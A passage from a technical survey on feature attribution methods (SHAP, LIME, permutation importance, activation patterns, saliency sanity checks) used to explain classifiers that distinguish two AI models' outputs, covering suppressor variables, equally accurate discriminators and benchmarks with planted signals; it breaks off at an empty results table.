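LIME, SHAP and saliency maps each explain the classifier's prediction for a single output, but a statement such as "the second model says 'certainly' more often" describes thousands of outputs. The usual way to combine attributions is to average their absolute values over many outputs. In the example, the SHAP value of "certainly" is 1.375 or 1.125 when the word is present and −1.375 or −1.125 when it is absent, so its mean absolute value is 1.25. The mean for bold text is 0.75.

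Absolute values don't show which model a feature points to. The signed average over all outputs doesn't either, because it is zero for both features. With independent features it is always zero, since each SHAP value is a deviation from the average over those same outputs. An analyst can instead average the signed values over only the outputs that contain the word. For "certainly" this gives +1.25, which points to the second model. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses the correlation between a feature's SHAP value and the feature's value.

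Averaging also combines how often a feature matters with how much it matters. Suppose the logit is linear and the features are independent. A phrase that occurs in half of all outputs and moves the logit by 0.4 has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.2. So does a phrase that occurs in 1% of outputs and moves the logit by 10. The first phrase is weak evidence of which model wrote an output, while the second is almost enough to identify the model. Lundberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of mortality risk, where some medical measurements had little importance on average but a very large effect for a few people. They recommend plotting a dot for every case instead of a single bar per feature. This is especially useful to an auditor looking for a rare harmful behaviour, which will usually rank low in a list of averages.

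*What do Reward Models Memorize?* also ranks the features within each case by absolute SHAP value and takes the harmonic mean of each feature's ranks, which gives more weight to the cases where the feature ranked high. A feature that ranks first in 10% of cases and hundredth in the rest has an ordinary average rank of about 90 but a harmonic mean of about 9.

Ranking words requires combining each word's attributions, which can differ between occurrences. Adding them up favours common words, while averaging them favours rare ones, so a name that appears only once can rank first. Signed scores can also cancel if a word points to one model at the start of an answer and to the other in the middle. An extension of SHAP separates such dependence on context from a feature's own effect. In the example, it gives "certainly" an effect of 1.25 in every output that contains it, plus or minus 0.125 depending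 on whether there is bold text.

Ribeiro and colleagues show people a few complete explanations instead of averages. Their method scores each word by the square root of its total absolute weight over all texts, then picks a small set of texts whose explanations together cover as many high-scoring words as possible. Readers see the words in context, but they miss any differences that don't appear in the chosen texts.

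Permutation importance gives a number for the whole dataset directly. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the outputs, leaves the other features alone, and measures how much worse the discriminator does. "Absent" here means that the output has the feature value of some other, randomly chosen output. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines it as a ratio,

reliance = loss with the feature shuffled / original loss,

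so that 1 means the classifier does not rely on the feature and 2 means its loss doubles.

Permutation importance can disagree with SHAP even in the small example. The logit there is positive exactly when the output contains "certainly", so that word alone decides every prediction. If the discriminator's probabilities are accurate, it is right about 75% of the time. Shuffling "certainly" reduces this to 50%, which doubles the error rate and gives the word a reliance of about 2. Bold text changes the discriminator's confidence but never its prediction, so its reliance is 1, even though its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.75. Permutation importance would give bold text some importance if it used a loss that takes confidence into account. Lundberg and colleagues can also apply SHAP to the loss, which credits a feature for improving predictions rather than just for changing them.

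Shuffling can create combinations of features that never occur in real outputs, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that the results mislead when features are correlated and the classifier is flexible. Removing the feature from all outputs and training a new discriminator avoids these combinations. However, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* notes that the result then depends on two classifiers and no longer measures how much either one relies on the feature. If "certainly" and "of course" always occur together, a discriminator may rely entirely on one of them, yet removing that phrase and retraining would not reduce accuracy.

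### Attributing the test statistic itself

All of these methods explain a discriminator, but two samples can also be compared without one. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) attributes the Wasserstein distance between the samples to their features. This distance measures how far the points of one sample must move, at minimum, to match the points of the other. The method divides the whole distance among the matched pairs of points according to how far apart they are, then divides each pair's share among the features according to how much the two points differ in each. It requires a list of numbers for every output, so someone still has to choose the features for text. Matched points also differ by chance, so features with the same distribution in both samples also receive a share.

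Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, explain a two-sample test on images. A neural network that they trained on other data turns each image into an embedding. For groups of n and m images with mean embeddings μX and μY, the test statistic is

S = nm/(n + m) × ‖μX − μY‖²,

and a permutation test gives the p-value. To find which images drive the result, they leave out one image at a time and record the change:

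influence of x = S with all images − S without x.

An image with positive influence makes the groups look more different, and one with negative influence makes them look more alike.

Javanbakhat and colleagues first tried this on dSprites, a set of synthetic images of simple shapes. One group had 200 squares, and the other had 160 ellipses and 40 squares, so the ellipses were the only real difference. In the mixed group, the median influence was above zero for the ellipses and below zero for the squares, as it should be. The p-value also rose as they removed the images with the highest influence. This rise is weaker evidence, because they had ranked the images by their effect on the same statistic that determines the p-value.

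They then compared 200 photographs of healthy retinas with 200 of retinas damaged by diabetes. Influence increased with disease severity, and mild cases often had negative values, which fits because they look much like healthy eyes. The severity grades came from outside the method, so this is a useful check, but nobody knew in advance how much any particular photograph should contribute.

Javanbakhat and colleagues find which parts of an image matter by computing the gradient of S with respect to the feature maps in one of the network's last convolutional layers. Feature maps are coarse grids that record where in the image the network has detected some pattern. They average the gradient over each map to get its weight, add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero. They then enlarge the result to the size of the image to get a heatmap of regions that increase the distance between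 the groups.

This is closer to explaining a classifier than they suggest when they call the two fundamentally different. The derivative of S with respect to an image's embedding is a multiple of μX − μY and is the same for every image in a group. A linear discriminator on the embeddings with μX − μY as its coefficients would have a gradient in the same direction, so the heatmaps show what such a discriminator would respond to.

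They again began with dSprites for the heatmaps, this time with 78,208 squares in one group and as many ellipses in the other. The examples they show highlight the squares' corners and the ellipses' curves. This was the only heatmap experiment with a known answer, and it was easy because each image contains a single shape on an empty background, so any method that follows edges would highlight corners and curves. They did not measure how often the heatmaps were right.

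The other heatmap experiment used brain scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease, with 918 slices per group. Javanbakhat and colleagues grouped the scans by the volume of the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's, so the groups were certain to differ there. The heatmaps highlighted the hippocampus and the surrounding medial temporal lobe, and they changed little across three ways of combining the feature maps. But the disease also affects other regions, and without a record of where else the groups differed, nobody could tell whether the heatmaps had missed a region that differed or highlighted one that didn't.

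## Why an attribution can name a feature that does not differ

Even exact attributions from the best possible discriminator can lead an analyst to a false conclusion about the two models. A feature can help the discriminator although it has the same distribution in both samples, and most attribution methods will then give it a nonzero attribution. Attributions are also ambiguous when several features carry the same information, because equally accurate discriminators may rely on different ones.

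### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose one model uses more bullet points than another, but their answers have the same distribution of lengths. Longer answers contain more bullet points whichever model wrote them, so twelve bullet points are good evidence for the model that uses more of them if the answer is short, but not if it is very long. A good classifier will take length into account, so length will appear in a list of the features it responds to. Someone reading that list could easily conclude, wrongly, that the two models write answers of different lengths.

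Length is a suppressor variable in this example. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes such variables in brain research, where scientists train a classifier to separate two experimental conditions and then treat its weights as a map of the brain regions involved. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1, even though the second sensor records none of the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

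Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a version in which the noise cancels only partly. Applied to two AI models, it has two features:

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂,

where z is −1 for outputs of the first model and +1 for outputs of the second. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normal with mean 0, variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8. Since x₂ contains only noise, its distribution is the same for both models.

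The value of x₂ allows the discriminator to predict part of the noise in x₁. The best prediction of η₁ is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × x₂, or about 1.01x₂. Subtracting it from x₁ reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288. For two normal distributions with means of −1 and +1 and the same variance, the ideal logit is twice the observed value divided by the variance, so here

logit = 2(x₁ − 1.01x₂)/0.288 ≈ 6.94x₁ − 7.03x₂.

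The weights are 0.70 and −0.71 when rescaled so that their squares sum to 1. The feature that doesn't differ, x₂, gets the slightly larger weight in absolute value. This isn't a training error, because adding x₂ to x₁ raises the best possible accuracy from about 87% to about 97%, even though no discriminator can do better than 50% on x₂ alone. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the feature that doesn't differ gets twice the weight of the one that does.

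Wilming and colleagues warn that a suppressor can have the largest weight, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. But weights depend on units. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words would divide its weight by 100. The mean absolute SHAP value doesn't depend on units, and in this example it is about 7.8 for x₁ and 4.0 for x₂. With only these two features, the suppressor can never rank first by that measure.

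When a classifier uses many features, the one with the largest attribution can be one that doesn't differ between the models. Suppose ten phrases are all slightly more common in one model's answers, and all ten also become more frequent as answers get longer. The classifier has to correct each phrase count for length, and the ten corrections add up to a large weight on length. Length could then have the largest attribution, even though it is the only one of the eleven features that doesn't differ.

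### Which methods give the suppressor credit

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many common attribution methods and found that most of the methods give the suppressor a non-zero value. The table shows the results of several methods on the example. For methods that explain a single output, it uses one with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The logit for this output is about −0.08, because the noise inferred from x₂ is enough to explain the high value of x₁.

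| Method | x₁ (differs) | x₂ (does not differ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.94 | −7.03 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 6.94 | −7.03 |
| SHAP, features varied independently | 6.94 | −7.03 |
| SHAP, conditional expectations | 3.09 | −3.18 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling the feature | 47 points | 16 points |
| Accuracy lost by removal and retraining | 47 points | 10 points |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

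LIME also credits the suppressor, since its weights for a linear discriminator are roughly proportional to the discriminator's own.

When SHAP fills in unknown features, the independent version ignores their correlation with the known ones, while the conditional version averages only over outputs that share the known values. The conditional version still gives the suppressor, x₂, a nonzero attribution, even though it takes the correlation into account. Revealing x₂ first doesn't change the logit, because x₂ alone carries no information about which model wrote the output, but revealing it after x₁ changes the logit a lot, and SHAP averages the two orders.

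Shuffling x₂ lowers the accuracy to 81%, which is worse than leaving x₂ out, because the discriminator then subtracts the wrong noise. Researchers often test an attribution method by deleting or shuffling the features it ranks highest and checking that accuracy falls. A suppressor passes this test, so Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that such tests share the weakness of the methods they are meant to check.

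The methods that assign no importance to the suppressor, x₂, measure how the discriminator's output varies with one feature while the other features vary with it, as they do in real data. An M-plot shows the average output at each value of the feature, and FIRM summarises how much that average changes. For x₂, the average is zero at every value. In the earlier example, longer answers tend to have more bullet points, which raise the logit on average by exactly as much as the discriminator subtracts for length.

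Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in their 2013 paper that turns a linear classifier's weights into what they call an activation pattern. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings of neural activity*, a study that decodes speech from brain signals, gives the general formula. For a discriminator with a single output s = w·x, it reduces to

a = Σₓw / Var(s),

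where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features over both samples together. Each entry of Σₓw is the covariance between one feature and the discriminator's output.

In the example, x₁ has a variance of 1.8 (0.8 from the noise and 1 from the difference between the models), x₂ has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. We can take s = x₁ − 1.012x₂, since dividing by Var(s) corrects for the scale of s. The covariance of x₁ with s is 1.8 − 1.012 × 0.506 = 1.288, and the covariance of x₂ with s is 0.506 − 1.012 × 0.5 = 0. The variance of s is also 1.288, so the pattern is (1, 0), which matches how we constructed the data.

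Neuroscientists still use the correction. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, applies it to the weights of a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier. The correction is less useful for comparing two AI models. When the two samples have the same covariance, the pattern of the best linear discriminator is proportional to the difference between their means, which an analyst with a list of features can compute without training a classifier. A pattern can also miss a feature that has the same mean in both samples but varies more in one. PatternGAM and PatternLocal extend the idea to non-linear models, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that they do better on benchmarks with non-linear data.

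### Whether crediting a suppressor is a mistake

*Explainable AI needs formalization* proposes that attribution methods should have the statistical association property, which means that a feature gets a significant non-zero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the target. A discriminator's target is which model wrote the output, so a method with this property gives significant attributions only to marginal differences. Haufe and colleagues argue that people rely on the property whenever they use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, discover new associations or decide what to change in the world. Methods that give suppressors significant attributions lack the property, so they can't reliably serve any of these purposes.

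They extend the argument to simple models usually considered self-explanatory, such as linear ones. The same two weights can mean that the model is combining two independent pieces of evidence or using one feature to remove noise from another. To tell which, an analyst has to look at how the features are related in the data. In one of their examples, x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target and x₂ is independent of it. The best model adds the two features and recovers y exactly. Its output is statistically independent of x₂, even though x₂ has a weight of 1, so it is unclear whether the model "uses" x₂ at all.

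One can reply that a suppressor is part of a real difference between the two models. Although x₂ has the same distribution in both samples, the joint distribution of x₁ and x₂ differs. Among outputs with the same x₁, those from the first model average about 1.26 higher in x₂. In the bullet-point example, when two answers have the same number of bullet points, the one from the model that uses fewer of them tends to be longer. "The second model uses more bullet points for a given length" is a true and useful description that has to mention length. Including x₂ also reveals more of the difference. The best accuracy corresponds to a total variation distance between the models of 0.74 with x₁ alone and 0.94 with both features.

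The statistical association property can also exclude features that together distinguish the models. Suppose one model uses either bold text or bullet points in every answer, but never both, while the other always uses both or neither, and every allowed combination is equally common. Each feature then appears in half of each model's answers, so neither is a marginal difference, and a method with the property couldn't attribute importance to either. Yet a discriminator that receives both features can classify every answer correctly. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions of this kind.

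Whether a suppressor should get credit therefore depends on the claim the attribution is meant to support. The credit is correct if the claim is that the discriminator responds to length, or that length is part of some difference. The same number is not evidence that the two models write answers of different lengths. *Explainable AI needs formalization* recommends a compatible approach to explanation in general, in which researchers first establish what users need to know, then define the problem formally, and only then design a method and test it on data with a known answer.

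The 2013 paper's examples may not reflect how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) replied in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* that these examples were special cases with weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of one resting patient, added an artificial signal to some of the electrodes in half of the trials, and trained two types of linear classifier to tell the trials apart. Electrodes without the signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak, and they seldom reached the top ten.

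The formula for the weights agrees with this. If the noise in x₁ had a variance of 0.08 instead of 0.8, the suppressor's weight would be about a third of the weight on x₁. Suppressors should thus cause less trouble when individual features separate the models clearly, as some stock phrases do for chat models from different companies, and more when the models differ only slightly. But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda simulated their signals on one person's recordings, and note that it is hard to tell which case a real dataset belongs to.

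If an attribution names a feature that the analyst can count, the analyst can simply compare the feature's distribution in the two samples. A feature with a large attribution and no visible difference is probably a suppressor or part of an interaction, and the analyst can look for the other feature involved. This check is harder with a neural discriminator that receives raw text, because an attribution to the word "the" may reflect something about the sentence that nobody has thought to count.

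### Equally accurate discriminators with different attributions

The earlier comparison of attribution methods used the logit −1.5 + 2A + B + AB, where A stands for the word "certainly" and B for bold text, and the two features were independent. Suppose instead that half of all outputs have both features and the other half have neither. The logit is then 2.5 for outputs with both features and −1.5 for outputs with neither.

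The logits −1.5 + 4A and −1.5 + 4B take exactly the same values on these outputs. No amount of held-out data could separate the three discriminators, because they give every text the same score. Yet their SHAP values for an output with both features are different:

| Discriminator's logit | Independent SHAP: A, B | Conditional SHAP: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 + 2A + B + AB | 1.25, 0.75 | 1, 1 |
| −1.5 + 4A | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
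| −1.5 + 4B | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each pair of attributions sums to 2, the difference between the output's logit of 2.5 and the average of 0.5. For −1.5 + 2A + B + AB, independent SHAP still uses the earlier averages of 1.5 if we know only that the output contains "certainly" and 1 if we know only that it contains bold text. Both averages include the logit of a combination that now never occurs, such as "certainly" without bold text. The attribution of "certainly" is the mean of 1.5 − 0.5 and 2.5 − 1, which is 1.25. Independent SHAP distinguishes the three discriminators only because it uses their scores on texts that neither model writes.

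Conditional SHAP averages only over real outputs. If we know that "certainly" is present, we also know that the bold text is, so whichever feature comes first gets the full 2 and the other gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 1 each. Two discriminators that agree on every possible output have the same conditional SHAP values, because the calculation evaluates them only on those outputs.

Conditional SHAP therefore credits bold text even when the discriminator is −1.5 + 4A, which doesn't depend on bold text. That is wrong for debugging the discriminator but better for comparing the two models, as with the biologist's genes, because the model that uses "certainly" more often also uses bold text more often. But conditional SHAP also credits the suppressor in the earlier example, so it doesn't reliably identify marginal differences either. It is also hard to compute for text, because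 it requires estimating what the rest of an answer looks like given any subset of its words.

Statisticians call the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, define the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose loss is within some tolerance ε of the lowest possible:

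loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε.

Babbar and colleagues compare two datasets by measuring how important each feature is across all near-optimal decision trees, repeating this on resampled versions of the data, and averaging the results. They use all of these trees because earlier work showed that researchers who each rely on a single good model can reach contradictory conclusions about the same data. They then look for the examples in one dataset that contribute most to the difference in feature importances. The method suits tables with meaningful columns. Babbar and colleagues say that feature importance is harder to interpret for inputs such as single pixels. Nobody could list every near-optimal neural network, either.

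*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* takes a related approach and reports the lowest and highest reliance on a feature across the near-optimal models. In the example of "certainly" and bold text, the range for each feature would start at zero, because a discriminator can be near-optimal without using that feature.

A less demanding option for neural discriminators is to train several with different random seeds and compare their attributions. *Signal or noise?* (2026) did this for networks that classify heart recordings. The networks differed only in their random seed and all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. On the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter, it was 0.57. An analyst who had trained just one of these networks could not have seen that another would highlight different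 parts.

Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out a suppressor, though. In the example with x₁ and x₂, every discriminator with an accuracy near 97% has to use x₂, because accuracy without it can't exceed 87%. Their attributions will all credit x₂, and so will the average over the whole Rashomon set.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Suppressors and interchangeable features make it harder to draw conclusions about two models from a classifier trained on their outputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show that attributions can also mislead about the classifier itself. They ask whether an attribution reveals how the classifier's output would respond if one feature of a given input changed by up to δ.

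The results apply to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output. It is linear if, when the classifier's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole classifier. The classifier itself need not be linear. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

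The theorems make two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline includes some values more than δ away from the input. Second, whatever the local behaviour in question, the class of possible classifiers contains functions that behave that way within δ of the input and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside that range. Neural networks of reasonable size normally satisfy the second assumption.

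Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any number, some classifier in the class has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its attribution. For example, if a discriminator uses only answer length, completeness makes the attribution of length equal to the logit minus the average logit over the baseline. If the logit is 1 for every answer between 250 and 350 words, the attribution for a 300-word answer is 1 minus that average. We can give the average any value by changing how the discriminator scores much shorter and much longer answers, so the attribution can be large, zero or negative. In every case, adding a few words to the 300-word answer or removing a few leaves the logit at 1.

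So no rule based on the attribution can reliably distinguish one local behaviour from another. For example, an analyst might use the SHAP value of length to decide whether the logit rises or falls as answers get longer. The rule's probability of being right for the worst-case rising discriminator and its probability of being right for the worst-case falling one add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. Nor can the analyst reliably tell from the attribution whether the discriminator responds to small changes in length at all.

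This result describes a worst case that real training might avoid, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions can fail in more ordinary cases. They show that, for a simple random family of functions with one feature, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the function at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with the actual effects of changing the features. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

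The theorems show that, without knowing more about the discriminator, an analyst cannot conclude from a positive SHAP value that more of the feature would raise the logit, or from a value of zero that the discriminator ignores the feature. They are no objection to a linear discriminator on word counts, because most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. Gradients are also reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input.

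The theorems don't directly cover a feature that is only present or absent, because such a feature has no nearby values, but something similar can still happen. Suppose a discriminator has the logit A(1 − B), where A is 1 if the answer contains "certainly" and B is 1 if it contains bold text, and the two features are independent and each appear in half the outputs. In an answer with both, deleting "certainly" leaves the logit at 0, yet independent SHAP assigns the word a value of 0.125 because it raises the logit in answers without bold text.

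Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the classifier again. If the output can't change faster than some known rate L, then n evaluations at random points within δ will detect a change of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and they never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that the analyst varies together, and for ten features they estimate roughly 20,000 evaluations.

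Such tests measure only how the discriminator behaves, so they don't solve the suppressor problem. In the example with x₁ and x₂, raising x₂ by 1 and rerunning the discriminator always lowers the logit by 7.03. This is an exact result about the discriminator, but the two models still have the same distribution of x₂.

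## Experiments in which the true difference is known

Nobody has a complete list of the differences between two real chat models, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution is right. Researchers therefore run tests in which they create the difference themselves. Some generate both samples from a formula, so they know exactly which features differ. Others add a marker, such as an invented word, to one class of real data and confirm that the classifier relies on it.

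### Images with built-in suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. Every image x is a weighted sum of three parts:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η,

where y is the class (−1 or +1), ρ is a random number unrelated to the class, and η is noise that is correlated across pixels. The pattern a is the true difference and covers parts of the upper-left and lower-left corners. The pattern d is a distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The upper-right pixels are suppressors, because a classifier can use them to subtract the distractor from the upper-left pixels.

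Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. With λ₁ = 0.08, these classified the remaining images almost perfectly. They scored each attribution method by its AUC over pixels, where guessing gives 0.5. This AUC is the probability that a pixel that differs gets a larger absolute attribution than one that doesn't.

LIME and permutation importance levelled off at a median AUC of about 0.6, even when the difference was strong. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlated features did moderately well. The activation pattern and FIRM, which in theory give suppressors no importance, came close to 1. In one dataset that Wilming and colleagues plotted, permutation importance gave much more weight to the upper-right corner, where nothing differs, than to the lower-left corner, where the difference is easiest to see. Permutation importance also picks out only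 a few pixels, which lowers its AUC. A second score, based only on the highest-ranked pixels, narrowed the gap but left the methods in a similar order.

These results agree with the theory of suppressors. They also favour methods that measure each feature's association with the class, because the benchmark defines importance as that association. Simple pixel-by-pixel correlations ranked second.

### A correction for non-linear classifiers

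The activation pattern applies only to linear classifiers. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it with a method called PatternLocal. It starts from a linear approximation of the classifier near one input, such as the one LIME fits, with weights w. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those close to the input, and computes the approximation's score s = w·x for each. The corrected attribution of feature j is

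aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, s) / (Var(s) + λ),

where the covariance and variance use the weighted examples, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable when few examples are nearby. With λ = 0, this is the activation pattern computed in one neighbourhood instead of over the whole dataset.

In their toy example, the class is the sign of uv, where u and v are independent signals. The classifier receives x₁ = u + d, x₂ = v − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The ideal score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals uv, and its gradient is (v, u, u − v). For u = 2 and v = 0.5, the gradient is (0.5, 2, 1.5), so x₃ gets a large attribution although it contains only noise. The corrected attributions are proportional to (0.5, 2, 0). The correction keeps x₁ and x₂ even though they differ between the classes only in combination.

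This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Among examples very close to the input, the three features vary almost independently, so the correction would barely change the gradient. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough for the covariances to reflect the noise that the features share.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of 40,000 images in which Tetris-like shapes determine the class. In some versions the background noise is spatially smooth, so pixels near a shape can act as suppressors. The main score was the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the true shapes. PatternLocal had a lower error than the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated. As the share of smooth noise increased, the other methods got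 worse while PatternLocal stayed stable. However, with moving shapes and smooth noise, two edge-detection filters that ignore the classifier did at least as well as PatternLocal.

Results were mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions, where a neural network had to distinguish round lesions from irregular ones. Across all attributions, PatternLocal's error was 0.166, compared with 0.171 for LIME and 0.101 for integrated gradients. When only regions with an attribution above 0.9 out of 1 were counted, PatternLocal had the lowest error at 0.102, compared with 0.196 for LIME and 0.166 for integrated gradients. Even then, 83% of PatternLocal's attribution lay outside the lesions, partly because it scores whole patches of pixels. For integrated gradients this share was 54%, though it varied widely between scans.

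PatternLocal may help less in practice, because an analyst comparing two real models has no known answer to tune it against. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to minimise its error against the known answer on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and several other methods had none. PatternLocal also needs examples that line up with each other, as brain scans do, and Gjølbye and colleagues warn that it may break down on user-generated content. With text, an analyst would probably have to apply it to a fixed list of features, such as word counts.

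### Whether a saliency map depends on the classifier

An edge filter can produce a convincing saliency map because the outline of an object looks like a sensible explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to catch attribution methods that behave like edge filters. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. Both tests remove what the original network had learned, so the saliency map should change.

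*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the attribution maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights or training data. Both methods modify the gradient as it passes back through the network. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found similar problems with other methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and gradient times input still showed the digit 3 for a network trained on random data.

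Methods that leave the gradient unmodified have done better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), they all produced different maps when the model's weights were randomized. For integrated gradients, randomizing the last layer alone reduced the rank correlation between the old and new maps to nearly zero.

Researchers still use these checks, but passing them shows only that the map depends on the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights test to a new image classifier and concludes from the low correlations that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong. The gradient of a linear classifier always passes this test because it equals the weights, so it changes whenever they do. It would pass even in the earlier two-feature example, where it assigns importance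 to a suppressor.

Shuffling the labels is still a useful precaution with a discriminator. If an analyst randomly reassigns the outputs to the two models and retrains, there is no real difference to find, so any phrase that ranks high in both runs is suspect.

### Planted words in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted invented words in three sets of English texts: short film reviews, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest version, a single invented word determines the label. In the second, that word determines the label only if another invented word is also present. In the third, the order of two invented words determines the label.

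They made each dataset 20% larger by adding texts with planted words, then trained two types of classifier: an LSTM (an older kind of network that processes words in sequence) and BERT (a language encoder from 2018). On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted words, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts. This established that the classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets were using the planted words.

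An attribution method should therefore rank the planted words first. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of planted words among the one or two top-ranked words, depending on how many words the shortcut used. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
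| Gradient times input | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.67–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of unknown or masked words | 0.71–1.00 | 0.47–0.99 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.66–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

An attribution method's success with one classifier or one kind of difference did not reliably predict its success with another. The length of the gradient was close to perfect for BERT, but its precision for the LSTM was only about 0.5 on every two-word shortcut. Gradient times input found the single planted word every time for the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 on one of the two-word shortcuts.

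Small choices within a method also had large effects. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced the precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. With the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, integrated gradients ranked the single planted word first in 29% of the short reviews. Using masked words as the baseline raised this to 71%.

These numbers come from one training run per classifier, and Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. Their best method for BERT, the length of the gradient, is also less useful for comparing two models because it doesn't show which model a word is evidence for.

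### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for, but an analyst comparing two models usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three signals in a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes switched the prediction to the signal's class more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal networks, whose predictions switched this way less than 10% of the time.

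They scored each attribution map by its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays with a tag, the maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image) and integrated gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67, so someone who suspected the tag could have confirmed it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the user knew to look for it.

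The maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. For normal networks on the same X-rays, the similarity to the ideal map was still 0.46 to 0.56. On dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal one. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it.

A user who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at images without one. On such hand X-rays, the maps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for the same three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the user. But they class 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity in their rule of thumb, so the maps did change. Still, a user with only one network has no normal map to compare with, and networks that differ only in their random seed can also produce quite different maps.

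Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They warned one group about possible planted signals but not the other. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw one type of explanation.

| What participants saw | Network relies on the signal, no warning | Network relies on the signal, warning |
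|---|---|---|
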